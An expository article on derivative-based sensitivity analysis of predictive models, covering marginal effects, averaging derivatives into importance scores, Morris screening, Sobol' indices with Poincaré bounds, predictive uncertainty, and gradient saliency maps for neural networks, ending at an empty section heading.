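# Derivative-Based Sensitivity Analysis of Predictive Models and the Role of Predictive Uncertainty

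## What does a derivative say about a predictor?

Derivative-based sensitivity analysis explains a predictive model by measuring how fast its output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. A predictive model here is any function fitted to past cases to predict an unknown outcome in new ones, whether a regression with three inputs or a neural network with a million. Social scientists call this measurement a marginal effect. Researchers who work on image classifiers compute it for each pixel and call the result a saliency map. Some of the newer work concerns models that return a probability distribution over outcomes instead of one number, and how to include the uncertainty in that distribution in the measurement.

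### The slope at one point

Statisticians usually call the inputs predictors, and machine learning engineers call them features. Suppose there are $D$ of them, so that a single case is a list of numbers $\mathbf{x} = (x_1, \dots, x_D)$, and write $f(\mathbf{x})$ for the point prediction, the one value that the model returns for that case. The sensitivity of the prediction to the $d$-th predictor is the partial derivative

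$$\frac{\partial f(\mathbf{x})}{\partial x_d} = \lim_{h \to 0} \frac{f(x_1, \dots, x_d + h, \dots, x_D) - f(\mathbf{x})}{h}.$$

In words: nudge $x_d$ by $h$, divide the change in the prediction by $h$, and let $h$ shrink towards zero.

A model might predict monthly rent in euros as $f(\mathbf{x}) = 500 + 12x_1 - 40x_2$, where $x_1$ is floor area in square metres and $x_2$ is distance from the city centre in kilometres. The derivative with respect to floor area is the coefficient 12, whatever the home's size or location. Gelman and Pardoe point out in *Average Predictive Comparisons for Models with Nonlinearity, Interactions, and Variance Components* that once a model contains nonlinear terms or interactions (one predictor altering the effect of another), the difference in outcome per unit of input depends on the values of the predictors.

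The derivative can vary with the point at which it is evaluated. For example, $f(x) = \sin(3x)$ has derivative $3\cos(3x)$, so its slope is 3 at $x = 0$, 0 at the crest near $x \approx 0.52$, and −3 at $x \approx 1.05$. An analyst who looked only at the crest would conclude that $x$ has no influence. The derivative also varies in everyday models such as logistic regression, a standard model for probabilities, where it equals $\beta p(1-p)$ for a predictor with coefficient $\beta$ and a predicted probability $p$. With $\beta = 0.8$, the derivative is 0.2 at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.038 at $p = 0.95$.

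A derivative is the rate at which the prediction changes at a point, but people tend to read it as the change in the prediction for a one-unit increase in the predictor. For a curve, this can be badly wrong. The function $\sin(3x)$ has slope 3 at $x = 0$, but a step to $x = 1$ raises the prediction by just 0.14. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, therefore recommend reporting the forward difference $f(x+h) - f(x)$ for a stated step $h$ instead of derivatives. They argue that interpreting a derivative requires a step size even though computing it does not, which seems right about how people read slopes. However, the forward difference doesn't capture what the function does between the two ends. With $\sin(3x)$, a step of one full period, about 2.09, gives a forward difference of zero at every $x$. Scholbeck and colleagues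 therefore add a separate measure of non-linearity.

### Units

The size of a derivative depends on the predictor's units, so a ranking of predictors by their raw derivatives partly reflects the choice of units. If distance is measured in metres instead of kilometres, the rent model's coefficient changes from −40 to −0.04, but the rents and predictions stay the same. Gelman (2007), in *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations*, gives a real example in which a regression of the logarithm of men's earnings on their height has a slope of 0.024 with height in inches, 0.00096 in millimetres and 1549 in miles.

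The usual remedy is to standardise each predictor by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation $s_d$. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to the standardised predictor is $s_d$ times the original derivative. If distances in the rental data have a standard deviation of 3 kilometres, the standardised slope is −40 × 3 = −120 euros. In metres, it is −0.04 × 3000 = −120 euros again.

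Gelman prefers to divide by two standard deviations. A yes/no predictor with both answers equally common has a standard deviation of 0.5, so two standard deviations equal the full change from no to yes. This makes numeric and yes/no predictors comparable. Rescaling can also change how predictors rank. In his regression of party identification on data from a 1992 American election survey, the coefficient was −0.98 for being Black and 0.49 for parents' party. After he rescaled the numeric predictors, the coefficient for parents' party rose to 1.66, while the coefficient for being Black and the model's fit stayed the same.

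A drawback of standardising is that the score depends on how widely a predictor varied in the sample, so the same function $f$ gets different standardised slopes in a survey of a single suburb and in a survey of a whole country. Gelman accepts this objection, which earlier critics had raised, but defends standardising as a reasonable default, though one that does not settle which predictor matters most.

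### Three ways to compute it

When the model is a short formula, a person or a computer algebra system can differentiate it to get an exact closed-form derivative, which is often instructive. But this method requires an explicit formula, and the derivative of a deeply nested formula can be exponentially longer than the formula itself (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015, *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*).

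Automatic differentiation needs only the program that computes the prediction. Any numerical program is a sequence of elementary steps, such as additions, multiplications and logarithms, each with a known derivative, and the software combines these derivatives using the chain rule. Baydin and colleagues work through $f(x_1, x_2) = \ln x_1 + x_1 x_2 - \sin x_2$ at the point (2, 5). In reverse mode, the software first runs the program forwards and stores every intermediate value. It then works back from the output, computing the output's derivative with respect to each of those values. One backward pass gives both $\partial f/\partial x_1 = 1/2 + 5 = 5.5$ and $\partial f/\partial x_2 = 2 - \cos 5 \approx 1.72$.

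One pass would also be enough for a million predictors. It typically takes two to three times as much computation as the function itself, plus memory for the stored values. Backpropagation, the procedure that trains neural networks, is a special case, so the software that trains a network can also compute its input derivatives. These are accurate to machine precision, although numerical problems in the original program carry over to its derivatives, according to *Challenges in automatic differentiation and numerical integration in physics-informed neural networks modelling* (2024).

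Finite differences require only that the analyst can query the model at chosen inputs. They use the definition of the derivative without taking the limit. For $\sin(3x)$ at $x = 0.2$, the true slope is 2.48. With $h = 0.1$, the forward quotient $(f(x+h) - f(x))/h$ gives 2.19, and the central quotient $(f(x+h) - f(x-h))/2h$ gives 2.44. A smaller $h$ reduces this error until rounding error dominates, because the computer is then subtracting two almost equal numbers. Computing time also grows with the number of predictors. When Baydin and colleagues timed a function of 50 variables, central differences took about 29 times as long as one evaluation of the function, while reverse-mode automatic differentiation took about twice as long as one evaluation.

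None of these methods can find a useful slope in a tree-based model. A decision tree predicts a constant within each region of the input space and jumps at the borders, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The same is true of random forests and boosted trees, which combine many trees. Scholbeck and colleagues show a tree that has learned a rough staircase approximation of a parabola. At $x = -2.5$ its derivative is zero, but a step of one unit crosses a jump and captures the change in prediction. For tree models, the workable substitute is a finite difference with a deliberately large step.

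### The model and the world

A derivative describes the fitted function near one point. Suppose a model predicts tomorrow's rainfall from a barometer reading. The derivative may be large and negative, but pushing the needle up by hand will not reduce the rainfall. Interpreting the derivative as the effect of an intervention requires additional causal assumptions.

Engineers often replace a slow simulation with a fast fitted approximation, called a surrogate, whose slope may also differ from the simulation's. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* that using a surrogate puts an extra layer of uncertainty and hypotheses between the inputs and the physical response.

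A derivative also doesn't measure how much a predictor improves predictions. Once a model is fitted, the formula for its derivatives doesn't use the observed outcomes, so a badly overfitted model has derivatives just as precise as those of a good one. To find out whether a predictor helps, an analyst can shuffle its values among the cases and see how much accuracy falls. Paananen, Andersen and Vehtari (2021) distinguish this approach from derivative methods in *Uncertainty-aware Sensitivity Analysis Using Rényi Divergences*. If a model has fitted noise through an irrelevant predictor, the slope may be steep even though shuffling that predictor doesn't reduce accuracy on new data.

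When predictors are correlated, functions with very different derivatives can fit the data almost equally well. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the same person's height measured with two tape measures, so they are nearly equal in every recorded case. Then $f = 3x_1$ and $f = 10x_1 - 7x_2$ make nearly the same predictions for all of these cases, but the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 3 in the first and 10 in the second. An analyst who has fitted only one of these functions cannot tell from it that the other would have fitted about as well.

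### Predictions with a spread

Probabilistic models address this by returning a predictive distribution $p(y|\mathbf{x})$, which assigns a probability to every possible outcome $y$ at the input $\mathbf{x}$. The point prediction is often the mean of that distribution. The distribution's width reflects both aleatoric uncertainty, which more training data would not remove, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge of the right model and which more data can reduce. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Nobody can predict the toss of a fair coin with better than even odds. Someone who does not know whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail" also has even odds of guessing correctly, but could find the answer in a dictionary.

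Bayesian models represent the two separately. The analyst begins with a prior, a distribution over the model's parameters $\theta$ before any data. Bayes' rule combines it with the data $\mathcal{D}$ into the posterior $p(\theta|\mathcal{D})$, which states how plausible each setting of the parameters is now. With the two tape measures, the posterior would keep both formulas in play. The predictive distribution averages over all the settings:

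$$p(y|\mathbf{x}, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y|\mathbf{x}, \theta)\, p(\theta|\mathcal{D})\, d\theta.$$

Its variance splits into two terms, which Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, label as follows:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y|\mathbf{x}, \mathcal{D}) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta|\mathcal{D}}[\operatorname{Var}(y|\mathbf{x}, \theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{\theta|\mathcal{D}}(\mathbb{E}[y|\mathbf{x}, \theta])}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

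Suppose only two settings remain plausible, and they are equally likely. One predicts a mean of 10, the other a mean of 14, and both have a noise variance of 9. The aleatoric term is then 9. The epistemic term is 2² = 4, because each mean lies 2 away from their average of 12. The total variance is 9 + 4 = 13.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions imply. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two classes overlap on one predictor but separate cleanly when a second is added, so the overlap was irreducible only relative to the first. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, makes a similar point about model bias, which some definitions count as aleatoric and others as epistemic. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proves that the standard definition of epistemic uncertainty conflicts with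 the standard way of measuring it. In Young's construction, the measure counts all of the uncertainty as epistemic, yet no amount of training data reduces it. Which uncertainty can be reduced depends on the kind of data one can collect. The working distinction between noise in the outcome and ignorance about the model is still usable, but a large epistemic term does not guarantee that more observations of the same variables will reduce it.

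### Equal slopes, unequal knowledge

A Gaussian process is a Bayesian model that puts a distribution directly on functions. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the textbook chapter *Regression*, define it as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. Here the random variables are the function's values at different inputs. A kernel $k(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{x}')$ sets how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. A common choice is $\exp(-|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}'|^2/2\ell^2)$, where the length-scale $\ell$ is roughly the distance one has to travel before the function can change much. With training outcomes $\mathbf{y}$, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and a prior mean of zero, the function's value at a new input $\mathbf{x}_*$ has a Gaussian distribution with mean and variance

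$$\mu_* = \mathbf{k}_*^{\top}(K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad \sigma_*^2 = k(\mathbf{x}_*, \mathbf{x}_*) - \mathbf{k}_*^{\top}(K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*.$$

The matrix $K$ contains the kernel values between pairs of training inputs, $\mathbf{k}_*$ contains the kernel values between the training inputs and the new input $\mathbf{x}_*$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The variance of a noisy outcome at $\mathbf{x}_*$ is larger by $\sigma^2$.

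The variance formula starts from the prior variance and subtracts the reduction due to the data. Take a single observation, $y = 1$ at $x = 0$, with $\ell = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$. The variance falls from 1 to 0.09 at $x = 0$. It is 0.67 at $x = 1$ and almost back to the prior value of 1 at $x = 3$. The mean returns toward zero and flattens, with a slope of −0.55 at $x = 1$ and −0.03 at $x = 3$. The slope at $x = 3$ is small because the prior mean is flat, so it is not evidence that $x$ stops mattering there.

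A straight-line model shows the contrast more clearly because its slope is constant. For example, a line of slope 1 might be fitted to ten observations that cluster around $x = 0$. The predictive distribution is narrow near the cluster and widens on both sides. Paananen and colleagues use Bayesian linear regression as their own example, and with one predictor and no intercept, their formula for the squared scale of the predictive distribution becomes $s^2(1 + x^2/\sum_i x_i^2)$, where $s^2$ is the estimated noise variance. With $s = 0.5$ and $\sum_i x_i^2 = 10$, the central 95% of the distribution extends about 1.1 to either side of the line at $x = 0.5$, among the observations, and about 3.8 at $x = 10$, far from them, although the derivative is 1 at both points.

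How fast the uncertainty band widens outside the training range depends largely on modelling assumptions. Haußmann and colleagues applied four methods to the same one-dimensional data, among them a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network. The bands were similar inside the training range but visibly different outside it. Slopes and differences are also unreliable there. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest on a noisy parabola between −5 and 5, and its one-unit forward differences became erratic once the step ended beyond 5.

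The plain derivative does not distinguish the near point from the far one. Averaging such derivatives over the data, the usual way to get a single score per predictor, does not distinguish them either. Paananen and colleagues designed their measure, R-sens, to capture the difference by differentiating the predictive distribution instead of its mean.

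## How do local derivatives become one score per predictor?

A model with 20 predictors, evaluated on 1,000 cases, has 20,000 partial derivatives, one for each predictor in each case. To rank the predictors, analysts usually average each predictor's 1,000 derivatives. The ranking can depend on whether they drop the minus signs before or after averaging.

### With and without the sign

Write $\mathbf{x}^{(n)}$ for the $n$-th of $N$ cases. Three common scores for the $d$-th predictor are

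$$\text{AED}_d = \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^N \frac{\partial f(\mathbf{x}^{(n)})}{\partial x_d}\right|, \qquad \text{EAD}_d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^N \left|\frac{\partial f(\mathbf{x}^{(n)})}{\partial x_d}\right|, \qquad \nu_d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^N \left(\frac{\partial f(\mathbf{x}^{(n)})}{\partial x_d}\right)^2.$$

The absolute expected derivative (AED) averages the local derivatives and then takes the absolute value, so positive and negative slopes cancel. The expected absolute derivative (EAD) prevents this by taking absolute values before averaging. The mean squared derivative $\nu_d$ also prevents cancellation, but squaring gives steep slopes extra weight. For every model, AED ≤ EAD ≤ $\sqrt{\nu_d}$.

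If $f(x) = A\sin(3x)$ and the cases are spread evenly over one full period, the slope is $3A\cos(3x)$. Over that period, the cosine averages 0, its absolute value averages $2/\pi$, and its square averages 1/2. The signed average is therefore 0, the EAD is $6A/\pi \approx 1.91A$, and the mean squared derivative is $4.5A^2$. Ranking by AED would place this predictor level with one that the model ignores.

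The signed average of zero still correctly describes how the average prediction would change if $x$ rose slightly in every case, because half of the predictions would go up and the other half would go down by as much. Economists call this average the average marginal effect and often want it, for instance, to estimate what a small change would do to a whole population. The EAD is better for measuring how far a small change in $x$ typically moves a single prediction, in either direction.

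The average derivative across cases can differ a lot from the derivative for an average case. Suppose that in the earlier logistic regression, with a coefficient of 0.8, half the people have a predicted probability of 0.05 and the other half 0.95. The derivative is 0.038 for everyone, so the average marginal effect is also 0.038. Some analysts instead compute a single derivative at the mean values of the predictors. In this example, the predicted probability at those values is 0.5 and the derivative is 0.2, about five times the average marginal effect, although nobody in the data has a predicted probability near 0.5.

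For a normally distributed predictor that is independent of the others, the signed average derivative equals the covariance of $x_d$ and $f$ divided by the variance of $x_d$. This follows from integration by parts, a step Kucherenko and Iooss (2014) use in a proof in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*. The ratio is the slope of the line that least squares would fit to the predictions. The AED thus captures only the linear part of the dependence, and it is 0 for $f = x^2$ with $x$ centred on zero.

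The EAD and the mean square can also rank predictors differently. Suppose one predictor has a slope of 1 in every case, and another has a slope of 10 in a tenth of the cases and 0 in the rest. Both have an EAD of 1, but their mean squares are 1 and 10. A few extreme slopes can dominate a mean square, which is a reason to prefer the EAD. The advantage of the mean square is that it is connected to variance, as described below.

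### The Morris method

Engineers faced the same choice about signs with a method that needs no derivatives. Morris proposed it in 1991 for slow simulations with many inputs, to find the few that matter. Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, describe the procedure:

1. Rescale every input to run from 0 to 1 and allow only $p$ evenly spaced levels. With $p = 4$, these are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.
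2. Choose a step $\Delta$, usually $p/(2(p-1))$, which is 2/3 for four levels.
3. Run the model at a random grid point.
4. Move one input by $\Delta$, run the model again and divide the change in output by the change in the input. The result is an elementary effect of that input.
5. Move another input from the new point, and continue in random order until every input has moved once.
6. Repeat from $r$ random starting points, typically between 10 and 50.

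Each path through $k$ inputs takes $k+1$ runs and gives one elementary effect per input, so $r$ paths take $r(k+1)$ runs. Morris summarised the effects of each input by their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If both are near zero, the input is negligible. A large $\mu$ with a small $\sigma$ indicates a linear effect without interactions, and a large $\sigma$ indicates a curved effect or an interaction.

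An elementary effect is a difference quotient with a deliberately large step. Positive and negative effects can cancel in the mean $\mu$, as can happen with the AED. For the V-shaped function $|4x - 2|$ on four levels, a step from 0 to 2/3 gives an elementary effect of −2 and a step from 1/3 to 1 gives +2, so $\mu = 0$. An analyst could still notice the input from its $\sigma$ of 2, but would have to read two numbers for every input and every output. Campolongo et al. therefore replaced $\mu$ with $\mu^*$, the mean of the absolute elementary effects, which is 2 here. They tested both on the g-function, a standard benchmark that multiplies such V shapes together, with 12 inputs and 130 runs. Most inputs had a $\mu$ of zero because of cancellation, whereas $\mu^*$ agreed well with a variance-based measure that requires much more computation.

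The absolute mean $\mu^*$ loses the direction of the effect, but computing $\mu$ as well requires no extra runs, so one can report both. If $\mu$ and $\mu^*$ have the same magnitude, all the effects have the same sign. If $\mu$ is near zero and $\mu^*$ is large, the direction of the effect depends on the starting point. AED and EAD can be compared in the same way.

Campolongo and colleagues also applied the method to a model of atmospheric sulphur chemistry with 56 uncertain inputs and five outputs, which took 570 runs of one to five minutes each. Rain intensity ranked first or second for every output. They checked the 14 inputs with the lowest overall ranks using a variance-based method and found that together these inputs accounted for less than 1% of the variance of each output. Modellers still use the Morris method as a first pass before a more computationally demanding analysis, according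 to *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), a paper on trust in simulations.

A large step can miss variation between levels. The wave $\sin(3\pi x)$ is zero at all four levels, so every elementary effect is zero, although its EAD is 6. Kucherenko and Iooss note more generally that the method cannot properly detect effects on a scale much smaller than $\Delta$. As the step shrinks and the starting points cover the whole range, $\mu^*$ becomes the EAD. They call averages of local derivatives over the whole input distribution "derivative-based global sensitivity measures", and they find $\nu_d$ the most useful in practice.

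### Shares of variance

It is hard to say whether an EAD of 2 is large without knowing how much the predictions vary. Sobol' indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', are easier to read because they are shares of the variance of the predictions. The total Sobol' index of a predictor is

$$S_d^{\text{tot}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(f(\mathbf{x}) \mid \mathbf{x}_{-d})\right]}{\operatorname{Var}(f(\mathbf{x}))},$$

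where $\mathbf{x}_{-d}$ stands for all the predictors except $x_d$. One freezes the other predictors, lets $x_d$ vary, and records the variance of the prediction. Then one averages this variance over the settings of the other predictors and divides by the total variance.

The total index includes interactions. Let $f = x_1x_2$, with both predictors independent and uniform between −1 and 1. For a fixed $x_2$, the variance of $f$ is $x_2^2/3$, which averages to 1/9 over $x_2$. The total variance is also 1/9, so the total index of $x_1$ is 1, and by symmetry so is that of $x_2$. Total indices can sum to more than 1 because each interaction counts once for every predictor in it. For both predictors, the AED is 0 and the EAD is 0.5.

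Estimating these indices takes $W(k+1)$ runs for $k$ inputs, with $W$ between 100 and 10,000, according to Campolongo and colleagues. Kucherenko and Iooss point out that computing a derivative-based score by finite differences at $N$ points takes $N(k+1)$ runs, the same formula as for total indices. Derivative-based scores can save computation by needing fewer points and, where the model's code allows it, by using reverse-mode differentiation.

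### From slopes to variance

A function with small slopes cannot stray far from its mean. The Poincaré inequality makes this precise for a function $g$ of one variable:

$$\operatorname{Var}(g(x)) \le C\, \mathbb{E}\left[g'(x)^2\right].$$

The constant $C$ depends on the distribution of $x$ but not on $g$. To apply the inequality to a model with several independent predictors, hold all of them fixed except $x_d$. The variance of $f$ is then at most $C_d$ times the mean squared slope in that direction. Averaging both sides over the other predictors turns the left side into the numerator of the total Sobol' index and the right side into $C_d\nu_d$, with $\nu_d$ now an average over the whole distribution. Dividing by the total variance gives

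$$S_d^{\text{tot}} \le \frac{C_d\,\nu_d}{\operatorname{Var}(f(\mathbf{x}))}.$$

Sobol' and Kucherenko proved this for uniform and normal inputs, and *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures* (Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues, 2012) extended it to a large class of continuous distributions.

For a uniform input on [0, 1], the smallest valid constant is $1/\pi^2$. The table applies it to three functions of a single predictor. The true index is 1 in every row because only that predictor can cause the predictions to vary.

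| $f(x)$ | Variance | Mean squared slope | Upper bound on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1/12 | 1 | $12/\pi^2 \approx 1.22$ |
| $\sin(2\pi x)$ | 1/2 | $2\pi^2$ | 4 |
| $\cos(\pi x)$ | 1/2 | $\pi^2/2$ | 1 |

The bound is exact for $\cos(\pi x)$. *Global sensitivity analysis using derivative-based sparse Poincaré chaos expansions* (Lüthen, Roustant and colleagues, 2023) characterises the function that reaches the bound as the one with the largest variance for a given mean squared slope. The cosine is steepest in the middle of the range, where a slope separates the cases into two equal halves, and flat at the ends. A straight line is as steep near the ends as in the middle, but a slope near the ends separates only a few cases from the rest. The sine wave has even less variance for its mean squared slope because it rises and falls repeatedly, so much of its slope only brings the prediction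 back to earlier values.

### Small bounds and large bounds

If the bound for a predictor is 0.01, the predictor and all its interactions together account for at most 1% of the variance. An analyst can fix the predictor at a typical value without changing the predictions much on average. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (Roustant, Barthe and Iooss, 2018) mentions 5% as a possible cut-off.

A large bound proves much less. Consider $f = x_1 + 0.01\sin(100\pi x_2)$ with uniform predictors on [0, 1]. The second predictor adds a tiny, fast ripple that accounts for about 0.06% of the variance. Because the ripple is steep, the bound for $x_2$ is about 6, compared with 1.22 for $x_1$, and its EAD is 2, compared with 1. Both measures rank $x_2$ first. That ranking is useful for assessing the effect of tiny measurement errors in $x_2$, but not for explaining why predictions differ between cases.

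Even when the bounds rank the predictors correctly, they can be too loose to screen out some unimportant ones. Kucherenko and Iooss computed them for a g-function with eight inputs. The most important input had a total index of 0.79 and a bound of 3.83, and each of the four least important had an index of about 0.0001 and a bound of 0.0005. A 5% cut-off on the true indices would remove six inputs, but the same cut-off on the bounds removes only four. The fourth input stays because its bound is 0.051, although its true index is 0.011. Kucherenko and Iooss also warn that for highly nonlinear models the ranking by $\nu_d$ can differ greatly from the ranking by total index.

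The guarantee behind a small bound holds only for the exact value of $\nu_d$, but analysts estimate $\nu_d$ from a sample. In another of Kucherenko and Iooss's tests, some estimated bounds fell below the true index when the sample had fewer than 30 points. The guarantee also requires a function with no jumps. A decision tree's predictions jump between flat regions where the slope is zero, so the bound would be zero even for a predictor that determines every prediction.

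For normally distributed predictors, the signed average provides a bound from below. If the predictors are independent and standardised, then

$$\frac{\text{AED}_d^2}{\operatorname{Var}(f)} \le S_d^{\text{tot}} \le \frac{\nu_d}{\operatorname{Var}(f)}.$$

Take $f = x_1 + x_2^2$, which has a variance of 3. For $x_1$, both bounds are 1/3, so the index must be exactly 1/3. For $x_2$, the AED is 0 and $\nu$ is 4, so the bounds allow any index from 0 to the maximum of 1, and the actual value is 2/3. A large AED can therefore show that a predictor matters, and a small $\nu$ can show that it does not.

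### Tighter bounds

The bound is loose partly because it counts every slope equally, wherever it occurs. Weighted Poincaré inequalities multiply the squared slope by a function of $x_d$ before averaging. For a uniform input on [0, 1], the standard choice is $x_d(1-x_d)/2$, which is largest in the middle and zero at both ends. With this weight, the bound for $f = x$ falls from 1.22 to exactly 1. The bound for $\sin(2\pi x)$ remains loose, falling only from 4 to 3.04, and the bound for $\cos(\pi x)$ rises from 1 to 1.07.

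This particular weight already appears in the 2014 survey by Kucherenko and Iooss. Heredia, Joulin and Roustant (2024), in *On One Dimensional Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, show how to build a weight that makes the inequality exact for a chosen increasing or decreasing function $g$ with mean zero:

$$w(x) = \frac{\int_x^b \rho(t)\, g(t)\, dt}{\rho(x)\, g'(x)},$$

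where $\rho$ is the density of the predictor and $b$ the upper end of its range. An analyst can first estimate how the average prediction depends on $x_d$, use that curve as $g$, and so fit the weight to the model. They tried this with samples of 150 points. For the sum $x_1 + x_2^2 + x_3^3 + x_4^4 + x_5^5$, the fitted weights gave the tightest bounds for all five inputs and the unweighted inequality gave the loosest. In a second test, where the inputs interacted, only the fitted weight gave a useful bound for the most important input.

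Their most realistic test was a flood model with eight inputs, such as river flow and dyke height, and two outputs, the overflow and the yearly cost of the dyke. The weighted bounds were close to the true indices for the most influential inputs, except for the effect of dyke height on cost, where they remained loose. The average cost is a roughly quadratic function of dyke height, and no increasing or decreasing $g$ has that shape.

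Another approach estimates the Sobol' index itself. Lüthen and colleagues write the model as a sum of special functions whose derivatives also form an orthogonal family, so they can fit the sum to the model's derivatives. In two examples, the estimates had less bias and variance than those from polynomial expansions, a common alternative. When Heredia and colleagues applied a weighted version to the flood model, it also gave a good estimate of the effect of dyke height on cost, where the bounds had failed.

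### The distribution of the predictors

All of these scores are averages over some distribution of the predictors, so changing the distribution can change the score even if $f$ stays the same. For $f = x^2$, the EAD is 1 if the cases are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and 10 if they are spread evenly from −10 to 10. Machine learning researchers usually average over the observed cases, while engineers more often choose a distribution that represents what they know about each input.

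The distribution also affects how tight the bound is. The Poincaré constant equals the variance for a normal predictor, 1.22 times the variance for a uniform one and 4 times the variance for an exponential one. For a straight line, the bound is the true index multiplied by these factors. Lamboni and colleagues tested a function of 20 inputs with several distributions. For a normal input, the bound and the true index were both 0.029. For a uniform input, the bound was 0.209 and the true index was 0.173. For an exponential input, the bound was 7.98 and the true index was 0.165, though part of that gap arises because the function is also curved in this input. No finite constant exists for some heavy-tailed distributions, such as the Pareto, which economists use for large incomes. Heredia and colleagues use a weight to obtain a bound for these distributions, provided that the variance is finite.

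Re-expressing a predictor can change its derivative scores even more drastically than changing its units. Roustant and colleagues give the example $f = x_1 + x_2$ with independent standard normal predictors. Each has a mean squared derivative of 1 and a total index of 1/2, and the bound is exact. If each predictor is replaced by its percentile, a number between 0 and 1, the model makes the same predictions and the Sobol' indices are still 1/2, but the mean squared derivative and the EAD are both infinite. This happens because a tiny change in percentile near the ends of the scale corresponds to a huge change in the original value. Standardising does not help, because it only shifts and stretches the scale. When a model is trained on ranks or percentiles, the tails can be expected to dominate its derivative scores.

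### Correlated predictors

*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* notes that Sobol' indices in their usual form require independent inputs. The bounds above do too, but real predictors are often correlated. In the earlier example of a person's height measured with two tape measures, $3x_1$ and $10x_1 - 7x_2$ make nearly the same predictions. Yet the EADs of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 3 and 0 for the first formula, and 10 and 7 for the second. Averaging doesn't remove this difference, because each slope is the same in every case.

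Treating the two measurements as independent hides the problem but does not solve it. The analyst would be evaluating the model for people who are 190 cm tall by one tape and 150 cm by the other, and the data include no such people. The total indices would be 1 and 0 for the first formula, and 0.67 and 0.33 for the second.

One remedy is to score correlated predictors together. Heredia (2026), in *On Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Multivariate Liouville Distributions*, divides the predictors into blocks that are independent of one another, and bounds the total index of each block. His starting points include the Brascamp–Lieb inequality, which for jointly normal predictors with covariance matrix $\Sigma$ becomes

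$$\operatorname{Var}(f) \le \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla f^{\top}\, \Sigma\, \nabla f\right],$$

where $\nabla f$ is the vector of partial derivatives. Suppose the two tape measures give standardised readings with a correlation of 0.999. The right-hand side is 9 for the first formula and $100 + 49 - 140 \times 0.999 \approx 9.1$ for the second, so the block scores nearly agree, as the predictions do. The unweighted inequality instead multiplies the sum of squared slopes by the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, here 1.999. That gives 18 for the first formula and 298 for the second.

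Heredia tested weighted bounds on the flood model with three correlated pairs of inputs, using 80 sampled points at a time. When the dependence within each pair was Gaussian, the weighted bounds were tighter than the unweighted ones for every block and both outputs. They were generally accurate, except again for the effect of dyke height on cost. Under another form of dependence, they were also loose for the pair of river flow and riverbed friction.

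The method gives each block a single score, so it does not divide the credit between the two tape measures. If their readings agree in every recorded case, there is no basis in the data for dividing it.

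## Which gradient methods are used on neural networks?

An image classifier that takes colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 predictors, three colour values for each pixel. Averaging their derivatives over many photographs would reveal little, because the same pixel may show sky in one photograph and a dog's ear in the next. Researchers therefore usually explain image classifiers one prediction at a time and display the scores as a picture.

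### Saliency maps

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns $\max(0, z)$ for a weighted sum $z$. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and a final step converts the logits to probabilities.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the derivative of a class's logit $S_c$ with respect to every colour value of an image. For the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, their saliency map shows the largest absolute derivative among the colour channels $k$:

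$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left|\frac{\partial S_c(\mathbf{x})}{\partial x_{ijk}}\right|.$$

One backward pass computes the whole map, and the analyst chooses little besides the class. The method is justified because the network behaves like a linear model close to a given image, with these derivatives as its weights.

Large derivatives tend to fall on the object in the image. Simonyan and colleagues used the derivative maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 image-recognition contest, although their network had learned only from class labels. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, whose system had learned from boxes.

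The maps have two well-known defects. Bright pixels are scattered over the background, and regions that strongly support the network's prediction can be dark.

### Saturation

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the second defect with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x).$$

The output equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. At $x = 2$ the derivative is 0, even though reducing $x$ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. The function has saturated, meaning that the input has already had its full effect and small changes to it don't affect the output.

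Large networks saturate too. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) follows the output of Inception V4, an image classifier, as a black image brightens into a photograph. The output for the correct class rises early and then barely changes. The derivatives can therefore be small at full brightness, even for the pixels that produced the classification.

Differentiating a predicted probability adds another source of saturation, because a logistic model's derivative contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which nears 0 when the model is confident. Differentiating the logit instead avoids this factor but does not address saturation from inactive ReLUs deeper in the network.

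### Sensitivity and attribution

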